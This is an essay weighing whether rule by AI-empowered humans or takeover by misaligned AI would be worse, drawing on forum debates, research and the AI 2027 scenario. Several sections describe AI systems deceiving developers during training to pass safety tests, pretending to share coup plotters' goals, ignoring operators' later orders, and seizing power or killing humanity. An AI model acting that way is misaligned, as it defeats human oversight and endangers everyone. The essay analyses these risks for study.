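# Which would be worse: a world ruled by a few AI-empowered people, or one taken over by misaligned AI?

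## What is being compared, and what would make one outcome worse?

Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every cognitive task. If anyone builds it, whoever directs it may be able to overpower everyone else. People who study this risk distinguish two kinds of takeover. In a *human takeover*, one person or a small group gains lasting, unchecked control of the world using AI that obeys them. In an *AI takeover*, AI systems gain lasting control of the world against the wishes of the people who built or used them. The usual worry is that this would happen through *misaligned AI*, meaning AI whose goals differ from those its developers intended.

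Reducing the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI can increase the risk of rule by a few people. Much safety research aims to build AI that reliably does what its operators want, and a would-be dictator needs that kind of AI too. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, call this the alignment dilemma, though they argue that the tradeoff depends on circumstances and that some kinds of research could avoid it. How worrying the tradeoff is depends partly on which outcome is worse.

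AI 2027, a fictional forecast of a few years of AI development, has an ending for each outcome. Researchers at OpenBrain, an invented American company, discover that their AI has been lying to them. In one ending, the company presses on because China is only months behind. The government spreads the AI through the military, and the country rapidly builds robots. Once there are enough of them, the AI kills every human with a bioweapon and sends out probes to colonize space. In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down, moves to AI that its researchers can monitor, and builds a superintelligence aligned with a committee of company leaders and government officials. This gives the committee power over humanity's fate. Its members use that power mostly well and release the AI to the public, but nothing forces them to. If they made their control permanent, that would be a human takeover.

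In both outcomes a superintelligence seizes power, but they differ in whose purposes it serves. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes both in terms of international relations: a state with superintelligence could turn a world of rival powers into a hierarchy with itself on top, and an AI that escaped control "might itself become the hierarch". The research organisation Forethought argues in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that the human version is possible because AI could replace the soldiers, officials and workers on whom even dictators now depend. In the passages reproduced in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models names both kinds of global takeover in a single sentence about the most catastrophic outcomes, without ranking them.

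### Likelihood, severity and expected harm

Someone who asks which takeover is "worse" may want to know which is likelier, which would be worse if it happened (its *severity*), or which carries more *expected harm*. A simple product connects these:

expected harm = probability × severity

Suppose severity is scored from 0, meaning no loss, to 100, meaning the future loses all its value. In an invented example, AI takeover has a probability of 10 percent and a severity of 66, while human takeover has a probability of 5 percent and a severity of 80. The expected harms are then 6.6 and 4, so AI takeover is the bigger danger even though human takeover would be worse if it happened. With the other numbers unchanged, human takeover would become the bigger danger only if its probability rose above 8.25 percent.

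Most of the debate concerns severity, as does the research note that started its current round, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025). When Davidson posted the note on LessWrong, a forum with a large AI-risk readership, a commenter objected that the argument works if alignment is easy and fails if alignment is hard. The exchange that followed shows how questions of likelihood and severity get mixed together. Davidson granted that the difficulty of alignment changes the chance of a takeover, and asked whether it also changes how bad a takeover would be, which was his subject. The commenter answered that it changes both.

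If that is right, an estimate of severity should be based on the kind of AI or person found in the worlds where a takeover occurs, not on the average AI or person. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an "easy" and a "hard" world are equally likely. In the easy world, AI takeover has a 2 percent chance and a severity of 30. In the hard world, it has an 18 percent chance and a severity of 70. The overall chance is 10 percent, and nine in ten AI takeovers happen in the hard world. The expected severity of a takeover is therefore 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 70 = 66, rather than the midpoint of 50.

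The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours rates AI takeover as its top problem, and in *Extreme power concentration* it places rule by a few AI-empowered people "among the most pressing problems in the world". These ratings also depend on how many people already work on a problem and how solvable it looks, so a reader can't infer from them which outcome the organisation thinks is worse.

### Two scales of badness

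Severity needs a scale, and writers on this subject use two, often without saying which.

One scale measures harm to people now alive: how many die, how many suffer, and who loses the freedom to run their own life. The other measures *long-run value*, the total worth of everything that happens from now on, including what is done with resources beyond Earth. On the long-run scale, the fate of the present population can look negligible. *The standard case for delaying AI* reconstructs an argument of this kind, in which lowering the risk of losing the future vastly outweighs the harm delay would do to people alive today, such as by making medical breakthroughs arrive late.

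Which outcome is worse can depend on whether we judge by the effect on people now alive or by the long-run future. A ruler might let everyone live more comfortably than today's billionaires but waste the rest of the galaxy on monuments to himself. For people now alive, that may be a mild loss, or even a gain if they don't mind having no say, but nearly all the long-run value would be lost. A misaligned AI might instead kill everyone and then build a civilization of flourishing digital minds. That would be about as bad as possible for people now alive, but the long-run loss might be modest.

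Long-run losses also come in all sizes. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, count as a loss of expected value even a technology that might let a totalitarian regime permanently seize 1 percent of all resources. (The estimates people have offered for full takeovers are much larger and differ widely.)

A universe with nothing of value in it scores 100 on the severity scale above. Human extinction caused by an AI need not score exactly 100, because the AI would still exist, and what it does afterwards may be valuable or horrible. Some outcomes score above 100. An *s-risk* is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed on Earth, and Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* that s-risks are comparable to extinction in both severity and probability. Outcomes this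 bad can greatly raise the average severity even if they are rare. If 95 in 100 human takeovers had a severity of 50 and the other 5 had a severity of 1,000, the average would be 97.5, nearly as bad as losing everything, although the typical takeover would lose only half.

Two commenters on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* disagreed about whether a grim regime that leaves some people alive is much better than extinction. One imagined a Hitler with no practical constraints who kills more than 95 percent of humanity and rules the rest, and thought this was not much different ethically from extinction. The other thought the two cases were extremely different, because survivors would still have a chance of changing things back. I think readers don't have to fully accept either intuition, because the answer depends on how large that chance is.

 

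MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if revolution against a stable global totalitarian regime stays possible but very unlikely, humanity keeps its "potential" but still loses most of its expected value. A 1 percent chance of recovery is worth about 1 percent of what recovery would bring.

### How moral views change the ranking

People who agree on all the facts can still rank the outcomes differently. In one possible AI outcome, a misaligned AI kills everyone quickly and painlessly, then fills the galaxy with machinery that feels nothing. In one possible human outcome, a dictator keeps the population alive and comfortable but powerless, torments a few thousand enemies for as long as the regime lasts, and leaves space empty.

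| Moral view | What it counts | Worse outcome in this pair | What could reverse the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarian | The sum of wellbeing over all time | AI takeover | The AI creates vast numbers of minds with good lives |
| Person-affecting | Gains and losses to particular people, above all those now alive | AI takeover | The dictator makes most lives worse than death |
| Suffering-focused | Mainly the amount and intensity of suffering | Human takeover | The AI's machinery can suffer |
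| Rights-based or democratic | Whether anyone violates people's rights or rules them without their consent | AI takeover, because it adds mass killing | The AI spares people and leaves them freer than the dictator would |

The total utilitarian's verdict is the least stable of these, because it gives no special weight to humans and so depends entirely on what the AI does with the galaxy. A person-affecting view depends much less on this, since happy digital minds don't compensate the people who died to make room for them. It can still favour AI takeover if the human rulers are cruel enough. One of Davidson's commenters remarked that extinction may be preferable to rule by people willing to inflict severe suffering on you.

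A rights-based comparison depends on which loss is meant, because "disempowerment" covers several. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates domination (someone holds illegitimate power over you), incapacitation (you lose the ability to build a flourishing life) and disenfranchisement (humanity as a species loses its influence over the shape of civilization). By this last definition, humanity is not disenfranchised when one dictator runs the world on whims, since a human still decides. People disagree about whether that makes human takeover any better. If each person has a right to self-government, it doesn't help the billions without a say that their ruler is human, and a democrat could call the two takeovers equally illegitimate. If what matters is that humanity steers its own course, human takeover preserves something that AI takeover destroys. Bales mostly leaves the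 evaluation aside, but notes that a cruel dictator losing control is different from a democracy losing it.

### Mixed cases

Forethought considers a case in which plotters stage a coup with AI that only pretends to share their goals. The coup succeeds at first, but the AI later takes power from them. This counts as an AI takeover because the definitions depend on who has lasting control, and people alive at the time could suffer the harms of both outcomes. The case depends on deception, since plotters would be less likely to rely on an AI that was obviously misaligned.

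An AI could also rule with partly human values. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung stress that alignment comes in degrees, and Davidson thinks developers might give an AI roughly the values they wanted but fail to make it averse to seizing power. If it then seized power, that would still be an AI takeover, because the developers didn't want it to, but the resulting world might contain much that humans care about.

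An odder case lies between these. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish an AI whose goals match its operators' goals at present (static alignment) from one whose goals keep matching as the operators change their minds (dynamic alignment). Suppose a ruler's AI faithfully pursues everything he wanted on the day of the coup, but ten years later he regrets some of it and orders a change. He still rules if the AI complies, but if it carries on with the old plan, the AI rules, guided by the values he held at the time of the coup. We can sort most mixed cases by asking who would prevail in a disagreement, although nobody may know the answer until one occurs.

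Some people think the distinction between human and AI takeover is overdrawn. *New 80k problem profile*, a post introducing the 80,000 Hours article, reports two complaints: that most takeovers will involve both humans and AIs seeking power, so they will be hard to classify at the time, and that most of the future's value is lost whoever ends up in charge. The first seems correct but fairly harmless to the distinction, since a takeover that is hard to classify at the time can still end with very different rulers. The second would matter more if true, because the two outcomes would then be about equally bad in the long run. But it is itself a claim about how bad each outcome is, so it needs an argument.

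### A short history of the question

Researchers concerned with s-risks considered this question early. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2014) listed whether controlled or uncontrolled AI would create more suffering as a question for further study. Vinding reports in *Thoughts on AI pause* that Tomasik puts the chance that human-controlled AI would lead to less suffering at 52 percent, which is close to even. That comparison is broader than the one here, because "human-controlled" covers democracies as well as dictators. In a January 2025 note, Davidson compared only human takeover and AI takeover, and leaned towards thinking AI takeover less bad. One commenter on the forum version called the topic a blind spot for LessWrong. Another replied that people at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on s-risks, had discussed it often, and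 recalled that various LessWrong users had considered it and concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation. Forethought's work on coups, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's paper and the 80,000 Hours profile all followed within the year. They made human takeover a more familiar worry but did not settle which outcome would be worse. Nobody has observed either kind of takeover, so both camps argue indirectly from how current AI models behave, how training shapes them, and what people have done with power in the past.

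## What would a misaligned AI do with the world?

A misaligned AI's goals could differ from what its developers intended by a little or a lot. An AI that was supposed to care about everyone's wellbeing might still do so but put too little weight on people's freedom, and it could build a world that most people would recognise and partly like. Or it might care only about the score that its training program recorded, in which case it would have no use for people. Much of the disagreement about how bad an AI takeover would be is about which of these is closer to the typical case.

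### Why an AI might turn out kind

Davidson bases his optimism on comparing the rewards that shaped humans with those that shape AIs. Evolution rewarded people for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, so they have strong selfish instincts. Growing up strengthens these instincts, because people repeat what benefits them, and selfishness sometimes does. Davidson thinks culture has got better at punishing selfishness, but the subtler kinds still benefit people because society can't read their minds or watch them all day.

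AI developers have more control. A language model first learns to predict a vast amount of human writing, including plenty of cruelty. Developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the highly rated ones. Raters look for helpful, harmless and honest answers. They never set out to reward selfishness, and they heavily reward answers that seem kind. Developers can also monitor what a model does, and to some extent what it thinks, far more closely than any parent could monitor a child. Davidson concludes that today's models already live up to human moral standards better than humans do, and he expects the same of future models, though less confidently.

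This is about behaviour, and what a ruler wants matters more. Davidson's next step is a claim about concepts. He thinks the world divides naturally into high-level concepts that humans and AIs both pick up, so an AI that misses the intended goal should land on something people can understand. If developers aim for "help people" and miss, they might get "please people", but probably not a goal that no human could put into words. This supports his view that an AI could seize power and still have roughly the values its developers wanted. (What the act of seizing power would reveal about its values is a separate matter, and it makes the picture darker.)

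An AI's values might also change as it learns. A thousand years ago, many people might have said that only God was good, and later science and philosophy led many to abandon that view. A superintelligence's values could change even more and end up strange to us. Davidson replies that humans who stayed in charge would change their minds too. That seems right, but their values might not change in the same direction as the AI's, or by as much.

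Commenters on Davidson's note questioned whether he was comparing humans and AIs on the same terms. One wrote that humans "talk a nicer game than they act" and that AIs facing human incentives might behave much as humans do. The same commenter added that evolved selfishness doesn't explain human behavior very well. People often offer half in the ultimatum game, for example, where one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer.

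The commenter did see one advantage for AI. A big restaurant chain often treats its customers better than a single owner does because it has more reputation at stake, and an AI company might be careful for the same reason. Someone replied that this difference was huge, since one model's bad behaviour reflects on millions of copies. But reputation gives the company a reason to make its AI behave well only while the company controls it. After a takeover, the company's reputation would matter only if concern for it had already led the company to give the AI better values.

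### Training on automated tasks

Davidson doubts part of his own argument. Internet text is running out, and he expects much of the training of future AI agents to take place in automated environments, where a program checks whether the AI won the game, fixed the software or improved another AI. These checks reward whatever completes the task, so an AI might come to want steady progress minute by minute, good use of resources and well-organised code, and to dislike falling behind schedule or doing anything the task doesn't require.

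These drives aren't cruel, but they give an AI no reason to make anyone's life go well. An AI with only these drives could run the galaxy efficiently without producing anything worthwhile. Davidson expects a misaligned AI to have other drives too, because developers would still train it to be kind, perhaps at the end of training. He isn't sure whether putting this training last would make up for how little of it there was. He guesses that such an AI would waste large parts of the future but still create a lot of value by human standards.

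How much kindness training an AI gets may depend on its job. Davidson expects AIs that work as counsellors, carers or teachers to get a lot, and those in engineering, logistics or research to get perhaps only a little. This is a concern because an AI that does AI research or runs computer systems seems better placed to seize power than one that works as a counsellor. He suggests training a software-engineering AI in a simulated company, where it deals with colleagues and customers and where evaluators sometimes grade how it treats them.

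One of his commenters thought the optimistic case would hold if developers stuck to text prediction plus a little RLHF, but didn't expect them to. OpenAI had already trained its o1 model with much more outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards the result and not how the model reached it. Another commenter answered that training data shapes an AI's values much more than any built-in tendency of the learning method, so developers can still control values by controlling data. When asked which data to filter and what the filtering should prevent, that commenter didn't answer in the thread. It's hard to see what one would filter in an automated environment, since the problem comes from what the reward leaves out.

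### Why good behaviour may show little

RLHF rewards an AI for seeming kind, whether or not it is. This may not matter much for a weak system, which can't plan a deception. But a capable system with almost any long-term goal has a reason to behave well during training, since developers would otherwise retrain it or refuse to release it. So an AI that wants to cover the Earth in solar panels would give the same friendly answers during training as one that wants to help people.

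This makes safety tests less informative as AIs become more capable. As an invented example, suppose that half of the AIs a developer might produce are kind, and that kind ones pass a test 99 percent of the time. If the unkind ones are clumsy and pass only 20 percent of the time, a pass raises the probability that an AI is kind from 50 to 83 percent. If they are clever enough to pass 95 percent of the time, a pass raises it to just 51 percent.

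Davidson accepts that developers may reward superhuman AIs for tricking them, but hopes they can bootstrap oversight by having people check an AI of about human ability, then having that AI help check a slightly smarter one, and so on. One commenter thought it quite unlikely that any oversight system could detect selfishness in a superhuman AI. Bootstrapping would answer this worry only if the first AI is trustworthy and each check works, because a misaligned AI that passed could help its successors pass too.

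An AI could also learn the wrong goal without any deception, which researchers call *goal misgeneralization*. In a well-known example, an image classifier that was supposed to identify tumours learned to look for measuring rulers, which doctors often put next to tumours when photographing them. Looking for rulers gives the same answers as looking for tumours as long as the two appear together, so training doesn't favour one over the other. The difference shows up only when circumstances change, as they would drastically if an AI gained control of the world.

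One commenter argued that this is evidence against Davidson, because trained networks routinely end up with goals quite unlike the intended ones. Another pointed out that Davidson had claimed only that AIs would care about things humans can describe, and a measuring ruler is easy to describe. The first commenter conceded the point but still expected the goals of more complex systems to be harder to recognise, while admitting to having no strong evidence.

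Attempts to explain what goes on inside networks provide some evidence against the idea that AIs and humans share concepts. When researchers replaced one component of a network with something that did what their plain-language description of it said, the network no longer worked properly, so the descriptions seem to miss something. In any case, a goal can be recognisable but worthless, such as filling the universe with measuring rulers.

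### How much could a small mistake cost?

If an AI's values are even slightly wrong, the future may lose almost all of its value. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk for decades, argues for this view and calls it the *fragility of value*. People value many things, including happiness, friendship, freedom, knowledge and variety. If an AI shared all of these values except variety, it might work out the best possible experience and repeat it forever in every mind it creates. Few people would think this future was nearly as good as one with variety, even though the AI shared most of our values.

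The argument depends on how the parts of a good future combine. Suppose there are ten parts, each scored from 0 to 1. If the future's value is the average of the scores, an AI that gets nine parts right and ignores one creates a future with 90 percent of the possible value. If the value is the product, that future is worth nothing, and one in which every part scores 0.9 is worth 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. Neither formula is very plausible, because a future without variety seems more than 10 percent worse, and one without music would still have value.

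Powerful optimization makes this worse. A person who doesn't much care about variety lacks the power to remove it from the world. A superintelligence that gave variety no weight would eliminate it wherever doing so freed even a little computing power for another goal. So the danger comes from having no concern at all for something important. Even a little concern may preserve much of it if providing it takes few resources.

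Davidson's picture of an AI with many drives is therefore more hopeful than one of an AI that maximizes a single thing, even if none of the drives is quite right. Fragility is also a problem in a human takeover, because a dictator whose values leave out something important could have a superintelligence carry out his wishes just as thoroughly. Whether human nature protects against this is a separate question.

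### What experiments on current models can tell us

Experiments give some idea of how training shapes an AI's values. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers fine-tuned existing models, training them a little further on a narrow set of bad examples. Models fine-tuned on code with security holes gave misaligned answers to unrelated, open-ended questions about power, harm and society. They could still refuse direct requests for harmful help, so the fine-tuning had not simply removed their safety training.

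Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad bad behaviour *emergent misalignment*. They later produced it in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. Sometimes a rank-1 adapter, a very small adjustment to the model's weights, was enough.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested whether this was an accident of how the training went. They varied the learning schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere, and found no strong example. A model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could also predict how misaligned its answers would be afterwards. Fine-tuning shifted this activity in similar ways for the narrow task and for the unrelated questions. These results suggest that something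 already in the model tied the narrow fault to the broader ones.

Pessimists can point out that, in these results, a little bad training worsens a model's answers on unrelated subjects, and that developers of powerful AI could easily leave some bad examples in by mistake. Optimists can reply that the misbehaviour is recognisable. The model seems to treat insecure code and other bad conduct as related, much as a person might, which fits Davidson's claim that AIs pick up human concepts. If bad behaviour spreads for this reason, good behaviour might too, though the experiments don't establish that. An AI with human-like vices could also be a worse ruler than an alien one that is indifferent to people.

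Zhang and colleagues note that the misalignment is also uneven, with models answering some questions much worse than others. The researchers also mostly measured answers, and a model that praises tyranny in reply to a question may not have any lasting wish to rule. The experiments do show that training an AI on one thing can change its behaviour across many others. This matters for any argument that adds up the rewards for kindness and the rewards for efficiency as though they worked separately.

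Other researchers have tried to measure what models prefer. *Utility Engineering* (2025), a paper from the Center for AI Safety, describes an experiment in which models chose between outcomes in many scenarios. The researchers then checked whether the choices fit a *utility function*, which gives every outcome a number so that the model always prefers the outcome with the higher number. For the choices to fit, a model that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C.

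Researchers at the Center for AI Safety found that current language models have surprisingly consistent preferences, and that larger models are more consistent. The Center's summary in the AI Safety Newsletter, *Utility Engineering and EnigmaEval*, presents this as a challenge to the view that AI outputs merely reflect biases in the training data. That seems too quick, because the data could be the source of consistent preferences. But the result makes it more reasonable to talk about a model's values rather than treat its answers as unrelated opinions.

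The finding is mixed news for takeover. A model with consistent values is easier to study and perhaps to correct before it becomes powerful, as the researchers hope to do. But it may also be better at pursuing those values, and fragility is worst when an AI efficiently pursues an incomplete set of values. We can't tell from consistency alone which values an AI has, since an AI devoted to helping people and one devoted to making paperclips could both be perfectly consistent.

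The choices were hypothetical too, so the models gave up nothing by picking one outcome over another. Experiments in which language models play economic games have the same problem. One of Davidson's commenters guessed from such work that Claude is probably more altruistic and cooperative than the median Westerner, but noted that the models don't stand to win or lose any money and couldn't use any they won. An AI that could take over the world would have far more at stake, and no experiment on current models comes close to reproducing that situation.

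### Might the AI's own flourishing count?

Apart from how much of what humans value it would preserve, an AI civilization could perhaps be valuable in its own right. If AIs are conscious, their happiness counts on most moral views that care about happiness. They might enjoy getting something silly, such as paperclips, just as people enjoy getting luxury watches. If satisfying preferences is what matters, AIs getting what they want might count even if they feel nothing.

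An advanced AI might be conscious. Humans and octopuses are descended from a very simple common ancestor, yet many people believe both are conscious. If they're right, consciousness may have evolved more than once and may not need a brain like ours. Many philosophical and scientific theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information rather than by what it's made of. But nobody knows which theory is right, and an AI could be very intelligent without having the features that consciousness requires.

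A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *intro to caring about ai alignment as an ea cause* argued that a single ruling AI would probably leave the universe almost entirely full of dead matter. The AI itself might be conscious, but it would still spend nearly all resources on paperclips or something equally irrelevant. Even if the AI were content, that would be a small good compared with what those resources could have supported.

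The objection is partly that someone who sets out to create good lives can probably create far more of them from the same computers than someone who creates them as a by-product. It is weaker if the AI wants its own happiness and makes a great many copies of itself to enjoy it, since pleasure is as good for whoever feels it when they sought it selfishly as when someone else provided it out of kindness. So the value of this future depends on both what the AI wants and whether it can feel. Training that rewards results may produce AIs that care about the state of the world and not about their own experiences.

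Human rule has its own problems. Few people are utilitarians, and most spend their money on themselves and their families. People also raise huge numbers of animals for meat with little regard for how they feel. An AI that learned from human writing could have picked up the same moral ideas, and might even act on them more consistently than people do.

Supporters of human control reply with a statistical argument. Imagine that there are 10,000 possible sets of values and that living people hold 100 of them, including yours. If humans divide the future equally among their values, yours get 1 percent of it. If an AI's values are a random draw from all 10,000, yours get 0.01 percent on average. If a single human rules instead, and his values are a random draw from the human 100, yours still get 1 percent on average, but as a 1 percent chance of everything.

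The numbers depend on both draws being random. An AI that learned from human writing wouldn't pick its values from all 10,000 with equal probability, and people who seize power aren't a random sample of humanity. If the AI draws from the same 100 as humans do, its disadvantage disappears.

A second reply appeals to *option value*, the benefit of keeping a choice open. If humans stay in control and later conclude that AI civilizations are wonderful, they can still create one, but if an AI takes over first, they can't undo the takeover. This argument is strong for broad human control but weaker for human takeover, because a dictator alone would hold the option and might never use it.

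The argument from AI flourishing can also be abused. Companies can train AIs to seem lovable, and people may then feel guilty about refusing them power. But an AI, like a person, can deserve good treatment without being fit to rule.

Forethought makes a related argument for deliberately handing decisions to AIs that reflect on ethics, even though their conclusions might seem alien to us. It argues that the future would probably be far from ideal anyway, and that human values would change greatly over long periods. Today's values could still govern the nearby region of space while distant regions were used to create as much value as possible. And on many philosophical views, what is truly valuable is what we would want after ideal reflection.

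All of this assumes an AI that tries to find out what is good and acts on it. A misaligned AI could understand ethics well and not care. Most people who worry about AI risk accept some version of the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that high intelligence can go with almost any goal. Some philosophers suspect that the ability to reason well and the ability to see moral reasons are more closely connected than this thesis suggests. Even if they are, an AI that sees a moral reason must also be moved by it before it will act on it.

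### Would it kill everyone?

One of Davidson's commenters thought extinction was much more likely after an AI takeover than after a human one. The commenter argued that almost no competent human wants humanity to die out, whereas a misaligned AI has unpredictable goals, many of which would lead to extinction even if the AI were not hostile to people. It might dismantle cities for their metal or heat the planet with its factories. It would also have reason to see people as a threat, since a species that built one superintelligence could build a rival.

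However, a superintelligence would give up very little by sparing humanity. The Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, and the Sun is one of more than a hundred billion stars in the galaxy. An AI that cared about people even slightly could leave them the Earth and its sunlight and use almost everything else as it liked. It wouldn't need to kill everyone to prevent a rival either, because an AI that controls the world could keep people from getting the advanced computers they would need to build one.

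These calculations apply to an AI that is already secure. During the takeover, people might still be able to switch the AI off, so by leaving them alive it would risk defeat as well as give up a little sunlight. In AI 2027, the AI uses the bioweapon only after it has enough robots to do without people, but an AI that was less sure of winning might strike earlier. An AI that put no weight at all on people's lives could also find it easier to kill billions of them than to watch them for thousands of years. Much therefore depends on whether training leaves the AI with a little concern for people or none.

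Outcomes between these are possible. An AI might kill most people in the fighting and spare the rest, or take apart so much of the economy that billions starve. Survival may not be worth much if the AI's only human-friendly goal is to preserve the species. It could keep people unconscious in sealed containers, which would be safer and use fewer resources than letting them live freely. An AI with broader concern for people might leave them free and prosperous on Earth while it took the rest of the universe.

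Whether a misaligned AI left the Earth alone would matter enormously to people alive at the time, but much less to the value of the long-run future. The Earth would be a tiny part of what the AI controlled, so the AI would give up little by leaving it alone, and most of the long-run value would still depend on what it did everywhere else.

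## Does shared human nature guarantee that human rulers would preserve something of value?

A human ruler with a superintelligence would have the same galaxy at his disposal as a misaligned AI would. Many people expect him to do better with it simply because he is human. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Nearly everyone values happiness, love, play and company, including most people who do terrible things.
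2. Once people have food and safety, most of what they want involves other people.
3. A ruler with a superintelligence could get what he wants.
4. So even a bad ruler would keep conscious beings in existence, and at least some of them would be happy.

If this is right, there is a limit to how bad a human takeover can be, but there may be no such limit for an AI takeover, because an AI might not want any of these things.

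Davidson leans towards thinking that human takeover is worse, but he accepts most of the first step. He thinks we know roughly how much human values vary, and much less about what future AIs will want. In the first version of his note, he wrote that an AI might have very alien values and do nothing worthwhile, and that this was less likely for a human. He also said that some humans may not care about extinction in itself.

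The second step comes from one of Davidson's commenters, who thought that people who have enough to eat mostly want others to feel or behave in certain ways towards them. The commenter had no specific evidence at hand but mentioned Maslow's hierarchy, a psychological theory that ranks human needs from food and safety upwards.

### Preferring a tyrant to an AI

Habryka (2026), in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, argues that even a ruler whom many of his readers consider evil would probably preserve something of value. CEV, or *coherent extrapolated volition*, is roughly what someone would want if he were wiser, could learn any fact and no longer had to fight to keep his position. Habryka points out that Putin has friends, probably loves some people, and shares most people's sense of beauty. He thinks dictators do many of their worst deeds, such as buying off cronies and crushing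 rivals, to stay in power, and would have no reason to continue once they were secure. His best guess is that the vast majority of humans, including bad ones, would want a world full of flourishing beings who are happy in human ways. He expects that most animals and current AI systems, extrapolated in the same way, would want something very different. He would therefore much prefer a future shaped by Putin's values to an empty or inhuman one.

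Some people would even rather have Hitler rule the world than the AI they expect, because humans would probably still exist under him in a fairly recognisable form. Someone who agrees with Davidson that even an AI that seizes power may have roughly decent values has much less reason to prefer Hitler. Thane Ruthenis, commenting on Habryka's post, thought that Putin in control of a superintelligence would be worse than extinction.

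Even if the first step is true of nearly everyone, the ruler might be an exception. In the discussion of a reply to Habryka, *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, one commenter guessed that about 1 percent of people have more sadism than empathy even when nothing is pressing on them. That is only a guess, but if it is about right, the floor is a strong tendency and not a guarantee. (People who seize power may also differ from the average person, which would change the odds.)

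The same commenter had looked at hereditary rulers, who had not needed to fight for power and often lived under little pressure. About half seemed to have ruled fairly well. The others listened to the nobles around them and ignored the commoners. Someone else questioned this, since people have always had reasons to blame a king's advisers instead of the king. These kings also still needed commoners to grow their food and fight their wars, so they are weak evidence about how a ruler who needs no one would behave.

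### Would a tyrant's cruelty reach distant stars?

Another of Davidson's commenters argued that a dictator would spoil only a small part of the future, because power-hungry people can have terrible goals for what happens around them, but few have strong preferences about other galaxies. The commenter expected life to be bad wherever the dictator could see it, somewhat bad wherever he could communicate without long delays, and pretty good in most of the universe.

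A ruler's cruelty could be confined to a tiny part of the galaxy, because distance would limit his control. If he sent an order from Earth to a star 100 light years away, he would wait 200 years for the reply. There are perhaps ten thousand stars within that distance and more than a hundred billion in the galaxy. If his cruelty reached only those nearby stars, it would affect about one star in ten million.

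Someone replied that most people have political beliefs about how societies should work and how everyone should live, and that these can be quite ugly. Religious beliefs can also apply to everyone. A man who thinks heresy deserves punishment would probably think so outside the solar system too. He might care less about heretics he will never meet, but with a superintelligence to carry out his wishes, he would need to give the order only once.

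Distance limits what a human ruler can supervise himself, but he could send AIs to do it for him. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* proposes putting a superintelligent AI on every probe that leaves the solar system, so that every inhabited star system has an enforcer that nobody can challenge. The AI would prevent violations on the spot, because news of them would reach a distant capital too late. The proposed rules, which are meant to protect people, require respect for property and forbid destroying the universe or creating astronomical suffering. But if this system could work, a tyrant could presumably use it to enforce his own rules instead.

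The argument from distance also depends on someone living in the distant parts of the universe. The commenter who raised political beliefs asked why a power-seeker would let people live free there when he could turn all the matter into stores of energy and keep himself alive for as long as physics allows. Ruthenis made a similar point to Habryka: a selfish dictator might put most resources into storage and maintain only a small bubble of activity around himself. Without a vast and happy civilization elsewhere, his cruelty would no longer be a small part of the whole. Habryka answered that the vast majority of people want children, and want their children to have children, so their descendants would eventually fill the cosmos.

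This answer seems reasonable for many possible rulers, but not for one who cares more about his own survival than about descendants. The distant regions go well only if the ruler cares enough to let people settle them, or at least doesn't want the resources for himself, but doesn't care so much that he tells the settlers how to live. Plenty of people probably meet this condition, but it's narrower than valuing love and company.

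### A ruler who needs nobody

Past tyrants provide only weak evidence that human rulers would preserve something of value, because they all depended on people. A conqueror who killed everyone would have had no soldiers, farmers or tax collectors. One of Davidson's commenters noted that Hitler tried to protect his inner circle while committing genocide against others, and thought this was largely because he needed the inner circle's cooperation. If he could have replaced anyone with an AI, he would not have had that reason to spare them.

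A different commenter listed advantages of Stalin over an AI that wants only paperclips. Stalin had to sleep, wanted other people's love and approval, would eventually die, and had only one body, which others could harm. Someone replied that a ruler with powerful AI might function as if he didn't need sleep, become immortal, and have superhuman protection from assassins. That reply leaves only the wish for love and approval, so much of the floor argument depends on whether only humans can satisfy that wish.

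The commenter who had brought up Hitler predicted that people would find AI companions just as satisfying as human ones, because someone could train an AI to have more of almost any trait than any human has. AIs could be funnier, braver, friendlier and more attractive, and an uncaring dictator might replace everyone around him with them. The opposing commenter saw hints of this in how people already use chatbots, but guessed that the desire for human company is so deeply built into us that most people would still choose it if they could.

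If a ruler's AI companions are conscious and enjoy their lives, something of value could survive even if humanity didn't. If they feel nothing, the ruler might be the only happy being left. Habryka argues that a mind designed purely to admire the ruler, or to lose to him in battle, would probably lack the mental machinery for suffering. He compares it to the ideal cow for meat production, which would be something like a pile of muscle and fat cells growing on their own rather than a conscious animal. He finds this reassuring, because it means a ruler who wanted admirers or enemies wouldn't fill the universe with misery. But an admirer who can't suffer may be unable to feel happiness either, so the same argument weakens the case that a human ruler would preserve something of value, unless the ruler wants others to flourish for their own sake.

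Two commenters on Habryka's post discussed what people want when they want power over others. One suggested that a sadist really wants the feeling of power and would be content to have it without any victims. The other replied that we could explain away every preference this way, as a desire for the pleasure of satisfying it. The first commenter then distinguished preferences that depend on enjoyment from those that don't. People stop wanting to watch a film if they don't enjoy it, but parents go on caring for their children even when it's miserable.

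If a ruler wants company only for the experience, a machine that made him feel loved would do just as well. But if he cares about people for their own sake, as parents care about their children, he needs real people whose lives go well. Most people care about someone in this way, but often only about family and a few friends. A ruler whose concern was that narrow might protect a few hundred people and have no use for the rest.

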